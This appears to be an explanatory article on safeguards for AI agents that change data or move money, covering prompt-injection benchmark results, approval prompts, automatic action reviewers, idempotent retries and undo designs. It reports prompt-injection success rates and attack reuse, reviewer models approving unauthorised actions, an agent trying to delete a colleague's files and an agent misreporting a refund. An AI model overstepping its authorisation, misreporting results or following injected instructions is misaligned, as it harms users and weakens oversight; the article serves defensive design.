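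On the other hand, the participants knew more than most real attackers. They could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The agent also always read their text, whereas a real chatbot may never open a malicious email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in tests, not the chance of a real breach.

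The newer models resist attacks much better. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks in training, so Astra may do worse against unfamiliar ones. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks from its earlier competitions and measures the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a scenario. That chance was 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

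| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Counted per | Could attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Attempt | Yes |
| Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Attempt | Yes |
| Gray Swan competition, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | Scenario, any number of attempts | Yes |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards | 1.4% | Attempt | Yes |
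| OpenAI's GPT-Red test, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Attempt | Not specified |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Scenario, up to 15 attempts | No, earlier attacks |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Scenario, up to 15 attempts | No, earlier attacks |

The table gives 8.5% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Astra, but Gemini's figure is the attack success rate for a single attempt, while Astra's is the rate after 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 74% of the time, so Astra's result is far better. The difference between Astra and Opus 5 is harder to interpret because the two companies may have tested different selections of attacks.

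Benchmarks of earlier attacks can also make new models look safer than they are. Gray Swan gives developers the competition's attacks on their models so that they can improve those models, and a real attacker can try something that isn't in the collection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026 and is running a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. The results of that contest should be more useful to someone choosing a product, because they will reflect the product's safeguards.

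The Decoder also reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but attacks could still plausibly succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios, an estimate that comes from dividing three by the number of trials.

### Why 1% may be too high for payments

Attackers can try again, so even a 1% success rate per attempt can give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If the attempts are independent, that chance after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*. The last column uses Astra's rate in OpenAI's test.

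| Attempts | At 1% per attempt | At 0.21% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 500 | 99% | 65% |

Repeated attacks aren't independent in practice. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, so nearly all attacks seem to fail in some situations. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a result from one setting is a poor guide to another.

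Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran such attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had already worked against, at least half succeeded again. An attacker can test texts on their own account and then send one that works to other people, with a much higher chance of success than the 1% average.

Even if an attack succeeds only 1% of the time, it can be profitable when sent to many people. Suppose a malicious invitation reaches 10,000 chatbots that can each make a payment. If about 100 of them pay €80 each, the attacker receives €8,000, and sending the invitations costs very little. Attacks are also more damaging than ordinary mistakes, because the attacker chooses the recipient and the largest amount the tool allows, while a mistaken payment often goes to a known supplier who may return it.

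For a calendar that sends no notifications, a 1% attack success rate may be acceptable, since the user can restore an appointment. A payment tool needs limits that hold even when an attack succeeds. The bank or the payment software could restrict payments to a list of approved recipients and cap the amount. The chatbot must not be able to edit that list.

It also helps to keep the payment tool out of sessions that read strangers' messages, but this isn't always possible. A chatbot that pays invoices has to read documents from outside the company, and a fake invoice can contain the attacker's account number without any hidden instruction. The software should take the account number from the company's supplier records and use the invoice only for the amount and reference. If the invoice shows a different account number, the software should hold the payment until someone has called the supplier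 on a phone number the company already had.

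## Asking the user before a change is made

A spending cap limits the cost of a wrong payment, but only the user knows whether a payment below the cap is the right one. An approval prompt lets the user approve or refuse an action before it runs. The protection it provides depends mostly on whether the user reads it.

A chatbot should check with the user when an action could do harm that is hard to reverse, or when the model has had to guess. Moving a dentist appointment on a private calendar is low-risk, but if the model guessed that the new time is ten o'clock, asking about the time is more useful than asking for permission to move the appointment.

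The harness has to block changes until the user approves them, because an instruction to wait can drop out of the model's input, as probably happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

### ChatGPT's four permission levels

In autumn 2026, OpenAI documented four levels for connected apps. "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it.

| Level | Reading | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
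|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | No prompt | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Usually no prompt | No prompt | Asks or refuses |
| Allow all actions | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt for supported actions |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review fall into five groups:

- contacting other people, whether by email, chat, comment or invitation
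- adding, changing or removing files and records
- altering an account's settings, including its security and who has access
- buying something or moving money
- passing on private details, such as health or identity data.

This covers almost every write action, since even moving an appointment edits a record. The list therefore doesn't show which changes ChatGPT will make without asking, so it's worth trying the common ones on a test account.

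Users can't choose "Allow all actions" in the standard settings for a whole account or workspace, though it may be available for a single app or connected account. This restriction is sensible because someone who trusts ChatGPT with a to-do list may not trust it with their email. The approval prompt sometimes has an "Always allow" button, but OpenAI leaves it out for members of managed workspaces, for connections that ChatGPT provides automatically, and for actions that need extra safety review.

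Companies may see different names for the levels. In July 2026, OpenAI listed the workspace options as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask".

Approval prompts are less convenient when nobody is there to answer them. For example, ChatGPT can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, but OpenAI says the task pauses if an action needs approval. A task meant to answer urgent mail overnight may wait until morning.

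### The rules in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for its browser agent. In Manual mode, Claude asks before each action. In Auto mode, an automatic check reviews each action and blocks any it judges unsafe. Skip mode has neither prompts nor automatic checks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in an October update that Auto would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On Enterprise plans, most new tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, still start in Manual, according to the company's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*.

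In a separate setting for connectors, Anthropic lets administrators set write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". The name "Needs approval" is slightly misleading, because the mode can override it. According to a third-party course page, *2.2 Modes and Governance*, Skip mode runs a "Needs approval" tool without a prompt, and Auto leaves the decision to Claude. Only "Blocked" has the same effect in all three modes, so an administrator who wants to rule out deletions should choose that.

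Google's agent Gemini Spark is designed to ask the user before it sends messages, modifies data, buys something or submits a web form, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. In the Chrome browser, Gemini may instead hand control to the user for some steps, such as finalising a financial transaction, accepting terms of service or creating an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

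| Action | ChatGPT apps | Claude in Chrome | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Depends on the level | Asks in Manual, automatic check in Auto | Asks |
| Enter sensitive details in a form | May ask or refuse | Asks in every mode | May have the user type passwords and payment details |
| Delete something permanently | May ask or refuse | Never does it | Asks, as for other changes to data |
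| Buy something | May ask or refuse | Never does it | Spark asks, and Chrome may have the user finish the payment |

Neither Google nor Anthropic treats these rules as a guarantee. Google warns that a scheduled task may take an unintended action while the user is offline and unable to stop it. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or switch to Manual when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

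### What a prompt should show

A useful prompt shows what will happen if the user agrees. "Allow the assistant to complete a payment?" leaves out the amount and the recipient, so a user could approve it expecting to pay their dentist €80 when the chatbot is about to send €800 to a stranger.

| Detail | Vague prompt | Useful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Account | "Your bank" | Household account ending 4417 |
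| Action | "Complete a payment" | Pay one invoice today |
| Recipient | Missing | Harbour Dental, account ending 0923, first payment to this account |
| Amount | Missing | €80.00 |
| Hard to undo | Missing | The bank may be unable to recall the payment |

For a calendar change, the prompt should show the old and new times side by side and say whether any guests will get an email. It should identify the appointment by name, since few users could check an ID like `evt_4821`. It also helps to mark anything the model assumed, such as a ten o'clock slot the user didn't specify.

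The harness should take these details from the tool call and the service's records. If the model has confused the dentist with the hygienist, its description of the change will probably contain the same mistake. A model that has followed a hidden instruction may also describe a harmful action as routine. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action.

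The prompt also has to reach the person whose account will be used. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors*, when someone in a Slack channel asks Claude a question that requires their own calendar, only they can see the approval prompt. If they choose "Allow with review", Claude reads the calendar and shows them the answer before posting it to the channel. The prompt is useful here even though the connector is read-only, because the risk comes from who will see the answer.

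### One action, a class of actions or a whole plan

Approving a single action is the safest choice, as long as the user reads the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can approve an action that the automatic reviewer has blocked. OpenAI says that this approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and that the reviewer still checks the retry.

Approving a class of actions saves time but requires the user to predict what the class will include. ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" groups actions by risk, while Claude's "Always allow actions on this site" groups them by website. Someone who allows Claude to act on a calendar site to move one appointment has also allowed it to change other appointments. Claude still asks before downloading files, entering sensitive details or granting authorisations.

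A class of actions can also grow after the user approves it, for example when an MCP server adds a tool. Anthropic's platform for building agents requires approval for every MCP tool call by default, so a newly added tool can't run without approval.

A user who maintains a project list in Notion complains in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, about having to confirm every change to a status or deadline. They suggest approving changes in advance for selected databases, or for 30 minutes of bulk edits, while still requiring confirmation for deletions, payments and external sharing. This narrower permission seems a better compromise than allowing everything in Notion.

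Approving a plan lets the user judge the whole task at once. In the older version of Claude's browser panel, Claude lists the websites it will use and its approach, then works within that plan once the user approves it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan just to adjust it.

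A plan can't include details the chatbot hasn't found yet. "Find the dentist's email and move the appointment to the time it gives" is a reasonable plan, but the user can't check the time until the chatbot has opened the email. For changes that are hard to undo, it makes sense for the user to approve the plan first and the final action separately.

### Fara-1.5 and permission already given

A chatbot should be able to ask for missing information without asking again for permission it already has. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe training a family of small browser agents at Microsoft to do this. The previous model, Fara-7B, always stopped before irreversible steps such as submitting a form or making a payment, but Fara-1.5 can complete them once it has the user's approval.

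The researchers sorted tasks by whether the user had given permission, specified the task fully and provided the necessary personal details. That makes eight combinations, which mostly reduce to four kinds of behaviour:

| Has the user given all the details? | Has the user given permission? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ask for the details, fill in the form, then ask before submitting |
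| Yes | No | Fill in the form, then ask before submitting |
| No | Yes | Ask for the details, fill in the form and submit |
| Yes | Yes | Fill in the form and submit without stopping |

The training examples for Fara-1.5 came from an agent running GPT-5.4, which attempted tasks while another model played the user. The researchers discarded any run in which the agent took an irreversible step without approval, then trained Fara-1.5 on the remaining good runs. They built imitation websites so that the agent could practise actions such as sending an email without affecting anyone.

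The definition of permission is strict. A request to book a flight doesn't count as permission to submit the booking, although many users would think it did. Asking again before submitting is worthwhile because the user may not have seen the price. The definition is arguably too loose when the user asks for a flight and gives permission to buy it in the same message. The agent then asks for any missing details and submits, even if the fare is much higher than the user expected. A price limit in the harness would prevent this.

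The published success rates don't measure how well Fara-1.5 decides when to ask the user, because no user took part in the benchmark runs. Whenever the agent asked a question, the software sent a fixed reply telling it to continue without inventing details or taking an irreversible step.

### Approving by habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve reflexively. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, since careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the requested actions were harmless.

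In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

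People may be more careful with their own files than in a test environment, where they have nothing to lose. Commands are harder to understand than a prompt to send €80 to a named dentist. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check does better. Even so, the fall during a session is a good reason to keep prompts rare.

Code reviews may show a similar pattern. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of AI agents' code. As people used the agents for longer, they approved more of the code, with the approval rate rising by 14.5 percentage points, and wrote 22% fewer comments. Some of the change could be justified if the agents' code had improved.

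Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

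*Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new Claude Code users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to still supervise the agent by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This suits editing code, where users can often undo a mistake, but interrupting can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

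### Letting a second model review the action

Automatic review replaces most prompts with a second model that decides whether an action may run. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have prompted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

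The reviewer's error rate varies enormously between tests. A miss in the table is a harmful or unauthorised action that the reviewer approved.

| Test | Misses | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | – |
| OpenAI, synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | – |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
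| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

The first row comes from an early version of Anthropic's reviewer and covers only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" code as consent to overwrite a project's shared history.

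A tired user adds very little to a good automatic reviewer when the danger is obvious. In the experiment with testers, automatic review blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The danger was much less obvious in the tests in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. The researchers' answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the request did not include that limit. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the data the agent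 had read.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers missed only 8% of the unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 20–26% in Codex and 20% in Qwen Code. They blocked only 2–3% of the authorised ones. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, the agents themselves no longer attempted any unauthorised actions.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't make up for a lack of clear rules. Larger models didn't reduce the misses in Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to do much better in Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage of the review. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it also blocked many legitimate actions.

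Yang and colleagues tested deliberately ambiguous requests, so miss rates should be lower in everyday use. The rules they added were also complete, which a user's own rules rarely are. But "clear out my old meetings" has the same ambiguity as the request to delete files, because it leaves unclear whether to include meetings that other people organised. Stating the limit in the request, or in a standing rule, takes a few seconds and helps the agent and the reviewer.

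A reviewer may also approve an action after identifying it as unauthorised. With the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 of the unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. For a connector that affects other people, a low authorisation rating alone should trigger a prompt to the user.

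### What it costs to review 200 changes

Suppose a chatbot makes 200 changes and gets four of them wrong. The user spends 10 seconds on each confirmation prompt and catches three of the four errors.

200 × 10 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

4 × 0.25 = 1 error that still passes

At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, the user would spend the same 33 minutes and let through between three and four of the errors.

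Now suppose 40 of the changes are risky because they send messages or money, and two of the four errors occur in those 40. An error in a risky change costs €80, and any other error costs €2. Asking the user only about the risky changes takes about seven minutes.

| Approach | Time | Errors that pass | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 0 minutes | 4 | €164 |
| Ask about all 200, catch 75% | 33 minutes | 1 | €41 |
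| Ask about all 200, catch 25% | 33 minutes | 3 | €123 |
| Ask about the 40 risky changes, catch 75% | 7 minutes | 2.5 | €44 |

Asking only about risky changes lets through more errors than asking about every change, but most of them cost little. It saves almost 27 minutes and adds €3 to the expected loss. If answering 200 prompts makes the user careless and they catch only 25% of errors, asking about every change both takes longer and loses more money. The user could spend 30 seconds on each risky change and still finish in 20 minutes.

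The saving depends on the software identifying the risky changes correctly. If one of the two €80 errors is in a change the software wrongly treats as low-risk, the expected loss rises from €44 to €104.

An automatic reviewer could check the other 160 changes. If it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, as in Anthropic's early test, the user would have less than one extra interruption on average. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 37% for Claude Code with ambiguous requests, which could mean nearly 60 extra interruptions. With clear limits the rate fell to 2%, which would mean about three.

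## Carrying out a change once, checking it and undoing it

A user can approve the right change and the chatbot can send the right call, and the service may still end up in the wrong state. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways this happens:

- The service makes the change, but the network loses the reply, so the chatbot sees only a timeout.
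- The service makes the change but doesn't show it yet, so a check straight afterwards finds the old data.
- The service makes only part of the change, for example creating an invoice record without the amount.
- Someone else changes the record after the chatbot has read it. If the dental practice has just moved the appointment to Wednesday, the chatbot may overwrite the new time.

A task with several steps can also stop halfway, as when a chatbot cancels a patient's Friday appointment and then can't book one for Thursday. Booking the new appointment before cancelling the old one avoids this, if the practice lets patients hold both briefly.

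### Thirty timeouts in 1,000 bookings

Suppose a dental practice's chatbot sends 1,000 bookings to an online booking system, and 30 of the requests time out. The system recorded 20 of those 30 bookings before the connection failed and never received the other 10, but the chatbot can't tell from the timeouts which bookings were recorded.

If the chatbot retries all 30 booking requests, 20 patients end up with two bookings. If it never retries, 10 patients have none. If it looks up each booking first, it finds the 20 that exist and resends only the other 10 requests, so every patient has exactly one booking.

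Checking before resending works here because the 20 bookings had finished. If four of them were still in a queue when the chatbot checked, it would find 16, resend 14, and create four double bookings once the queue cleared.

An idempotency key is a label that the chatbot's software attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of making another booking. The software can then resend a batch of 30 booking requests even if it doesn't know which ones went through.

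| What the software does with the 30 timeouts | Double bookings | Missing bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Retries all of them | 20 | 0 |
| Retries none of them | 0 | 10 |
| Looks each one up and retries the missing ones | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 4 of the 20 still in a queue | 4 | 0 |
| Retries all of them with their original keys | 0 | 0 |

### How often models duplicate a change

The best models already check whether a change went through before they retry it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on six simulated services with built-in faults such as lost replies. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When a service had made a change but its reply was lost, six leading models duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

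The leading models did far worse when the original request was still in progress, duplicating the change in 56% of runs. They checked for the change, didn't find it, and retried before the original request had finished. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the network delivered a request twice, all the leading models created duplicates in about 74% of runs, because no error prompted them to check.

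Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests by itself. Suppose a chatbot always completes a lost booking within five minutes, which requires resending it within that time. If the original request wasn't lost but takes effect after ten minutes, the chatbot sees the same things during the first five minutes as if the request had been lost, so it resends the booking and creates a duplicate. In general, if the chatbot completes lost requests within time *T*, and a finished change takes time λ to become visible, a duplicate is certain whenever the delay is longer than *T* + λ.

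Waiting longer helps if the service has a short, known limit on delays. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of tasks exactly right. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait raised that to only 84%. When every service accepted keys, agents got 92% right under the same delays, and the average task took less than a minute of simulated time.

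Across all the faults in this part of the test, offering keys on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without added instruction. Agents retried 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second.

These rates come from runs with deliberate faults, so they don't show how often a real calendar would end up with duplicates. But the result for automatic retries matters for almost any connector, because many programming libraries retry failed requests without telling the model. Adding such retries reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. Developers should switch them off for any write that has no key.

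### One change, step by step

For the dentist appointment, a careful harness would go through these steps:

1. **Read the current state.** Fetch the appointment live and save its time, guests and version label, if the service provides one.
2. **Prepare a draft or preview.** Show the user the old and new times before anything changes. Some services offer a dry run, which tests a request without carrying it out.
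3. **Send the change with an idempotency key.** Create the key and store it before the first attempt, then use the same one for every retry.
4. **Read the result back.** Fetch the appointment again and compare every field that should have changed, and those that should have stayed the same.
5. **Report only what the service confirmed.** If the check is inconclusive, the chatbot should say that it doesn't know whether the appointment moved.

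Many services use the version label to detect changes by other people. They accept an update only if the record still has the version the software read. If the practice has moved the appointment in the meantime, the service rejects the update. The chatbot should then show the user the new details and ask again, because the user's approval was based on the old ones.

Having the harness manage the key is safer than leaving it to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key after a timeout and sometimes displayed a second, invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra got every decision right. The tests ran with reasoning switched off, so Luna may do better in normal use, but there is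 little reason to give the model this choice.

A key also needs to identify one intended action. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. A user who wants two identical bookings may therefore get only one, because both requests have the same key. Using a random key for each intended action avoids this. Services may also delete old keys. The rules in *RetryBench* kept them for 24 hours, after which using the same key would not by itself make a retry safe.

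### When the service has no keys

Without keys, the developer can often make the request itself idempotent, for example by setting an appointment's new time instead of moving it by one day. Making an edit conditional on the record's version also keeps it from being applied twice, because the first successful attempt changes the version and the service rejects the second. Some services let the software choose a new record's ID, so a second attempt to create the record with that ID fails because the ID already exists.

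If none of this is possible, the harness has to check whether the change was made before retrying. A search index can lag behind the actual records, so the choice of source matters. In Li's test, when a reply was lost, agents that checked before resending created duplicates in 13.4% of cases if the data they read could be out of date, and in 0.8% if it was always current. Listing a calendar's events may therefore be a better check than searching for the event.

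The harness should also allow for requests still in progress. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request created a duplicate. Almost all had waited for the search index to catch up, but not for the original request to finish.

When the chatbot can't establish what happened, it should stop and tell the user. The leading models created fewer duplicates on services where they couldn't check (13%) than on services where they could (28–31%), because they usually asked a human operator for help. The simulated operator always knew the answer, whereas a real user might have to phone the dentist to find out. That is still better than arriving to find two appointments or none.

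### What checking before a retry achieved

Mansoor and colleagues built the check into a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the service shows the intended result. It retries only if the result is missing, and if the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. The wrapper also attaches a key to every attempt.

In their August 2026 paper, they report testing it with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The baseline was the same model, instructed to retry failed calls without checking. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had been sent.

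| Task | Faults | Success without wrapper | Success with wrapper | Duplicates without wrapper | Duplicates with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper clearly helped, but the baseline was easy to beat because the model was told to do the wrong thing in it. Each figure comes from only 25 runs. The researchers call the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but two of their six comparisons fall just short of the usual threshold.

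With the wrapper and a high level of faults, every run counted as a success, even though a fifth of them contained a duplicate. A company that tests its own connector should therefore count duplicates separately.

A smaller experiment compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. Checking alone did slightly better, with 80% success and 20% duplicates, against 72% and 28% for the full wrapper. The difference may be due to chance, but the results suggest that most of the benefit came from the check. Checking adds at least one extra read and a short wait after each unclear reply, which seems worthwhile for a booking or an email. Someone also has to write a check for each kind of action, and a check that only confirms that a record exists won't detect that the record is half-finished.

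Recovering from a fault is still much harder for agents than doing the original task. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when the researchers introduced no faults, but only 39.0% when they did. Among the tasks that agents could complete when there were no faults, idempotency raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5%.

### NOD: checking the change before sending it

Reading the result back shows whether the service did what the call requested, but the call itself may have been wrong. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *No Action Without a NOD*, published a design in May 2026 that tries to catch such mistakes beforehand. It divides the work between three roles, each played by a language model:

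- The Navigator keeps a written record of the user's goal, the restrictions, any missing information and the progress so far.
- The Operator talks to the user and proposes actions.
- The Director reviews any action that would change data, and can approve it, send it back for revision or block it.

The written record helps because, without it, a single model has to work out the state of the task from the whole conversation at every turn. The Director doesn't review actions that only read data.

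The researchers tested NOD on simulated retail and airline customer service, with six small open-weight models as Navigator and Operator and GPT-5.1 as Director. Compared with the same small models working alone, NOD raised the share of completed tasks by 4.0 to 23.7 percentage points. The share of executed changes that were correct rose by 4.5 to 25.8 points.

NOD usually did better than four other methods, including a model that reviewed its own actions and a group of models that voted. But for three of the six models, its lead over the best alternative on completed airline tasks was less than 1.5 points. When GPT-5.1 played all three roles, the share of tasks completed rose from 60.8% to 69.3% in retail but only from 52.0% to 54.0% in the airline test. The benefit is therefore likely to be smaller for a company that already uses a strong model.

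NOD took about 13% more turns than the small models alone in the retail test and 24% more in the airline test. It consulted the Director on about 27% of turns in retail and 18% in airline. The Navigator rewrites its whole record at every turn, so the amount of text processed probably rises by more than the number of turns. A stricter Director let through fewer wrong changes in retail but also reduced the number of completed tasks.

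The agent's final report also needs care. In one of the paper's own examples of success, a customer was exchanging earbuds for a cheaper pair, with a refund of $26.48 to a gift card that held $17. The agent made the right exchange but then told the customer that the card's balance left a "$9.48 shortfall". There was no shortfall, because a refund adds to the balance, and none appeared in the shop's reply. The harness could avoid this kind of error by taking the amounts in the final message from the service's reply.

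### Restoring a version or reversing an action

Some wrong changes will get past every check, so the user also needs a way to undo them. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued early on for building this into the software that carries out a model's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action, so software can let the model act first as long as the user can undo the result or the possible damage is limited.

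GoEX can undo a change in two ways. Versioning keeps the earlier state and restores it, using the version-control program Git for files and database transactions for data. This is dependable but takes up storage, and other users of a database may have to wait until the change is final. Reversal runs an opposite action, such as deleting a record the model has just created. It scales better, but someone has to know which action reverses the original.

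The developer can supply pairs of actions and reversals, or GoEX can have the model write the reversal. For files and databases, GoEX can test the reversal on a copy first. For other services, it records whether each reversal worked, which allows the model "to be wrong at most once". Even one failed reversal may be unacceptable in a customer database, so pairs written and tested by the developer are a better choice there.

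Restoring an old version can erase later changes that should be kept. If a chatbot moves the wrong appointment on Monday and the practice restores Monday morning's calendar on Wednesday, the practice also loses every booking made since. It is usually better to restore only the entry the chatbot changed, after checking that nobody has edited it again.

When GoEX can't undo an action, it limits the possible damage by restricting which credentials the software can use. To send a Slack message, for example, the software gets the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials.

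### Cancelling a half-finished task

Bookings with outside companies often have no earlier version to restore, so the chatbot can only take a compensating action, such as a cancellation, which offsets the first action without erasing it. A hotel may keep a fee, and if the chatbot moved an appointment, someone else may have taken the old slot.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs every tool call and, if a later step fails permanently, runs the matching cancellations in reverse order. A developer can name the cancelling tool in a tool's MCP description, for example by listing `cancel_flight` in the description of `book_flight`. This label is the researchers' own extension to MCP, so other clients can't be expected to use it.

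In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC correctly cancelled the first two bookings in two of three runs, while ordinary agents never did. With GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs. This is too few runs to judge the method, but the failures show that it isn't yet dependable.

RAC also treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a way to reverse the action. This is dangerous for an email or a payment, and a company would do better to require approval for any write without a known reversal. The log should also record a timeout as "unknown" instead of "failed". Otherwise, the software may not cancel a booking that went through despite the timeout.

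### Holding back what can't be undone

Several research groups have adapted database transactions to agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a task that takes effect only if it meets all its conditions. Otherwise, the software undoes the steps already taken or compensates for them.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to be finalized. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

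The researchers tested 500 cases in which the email should not have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed. Atomix sent none of these emails, while a method that relied on compensation sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 valid emails. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, 300 of the 500 unwanted ones went out, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

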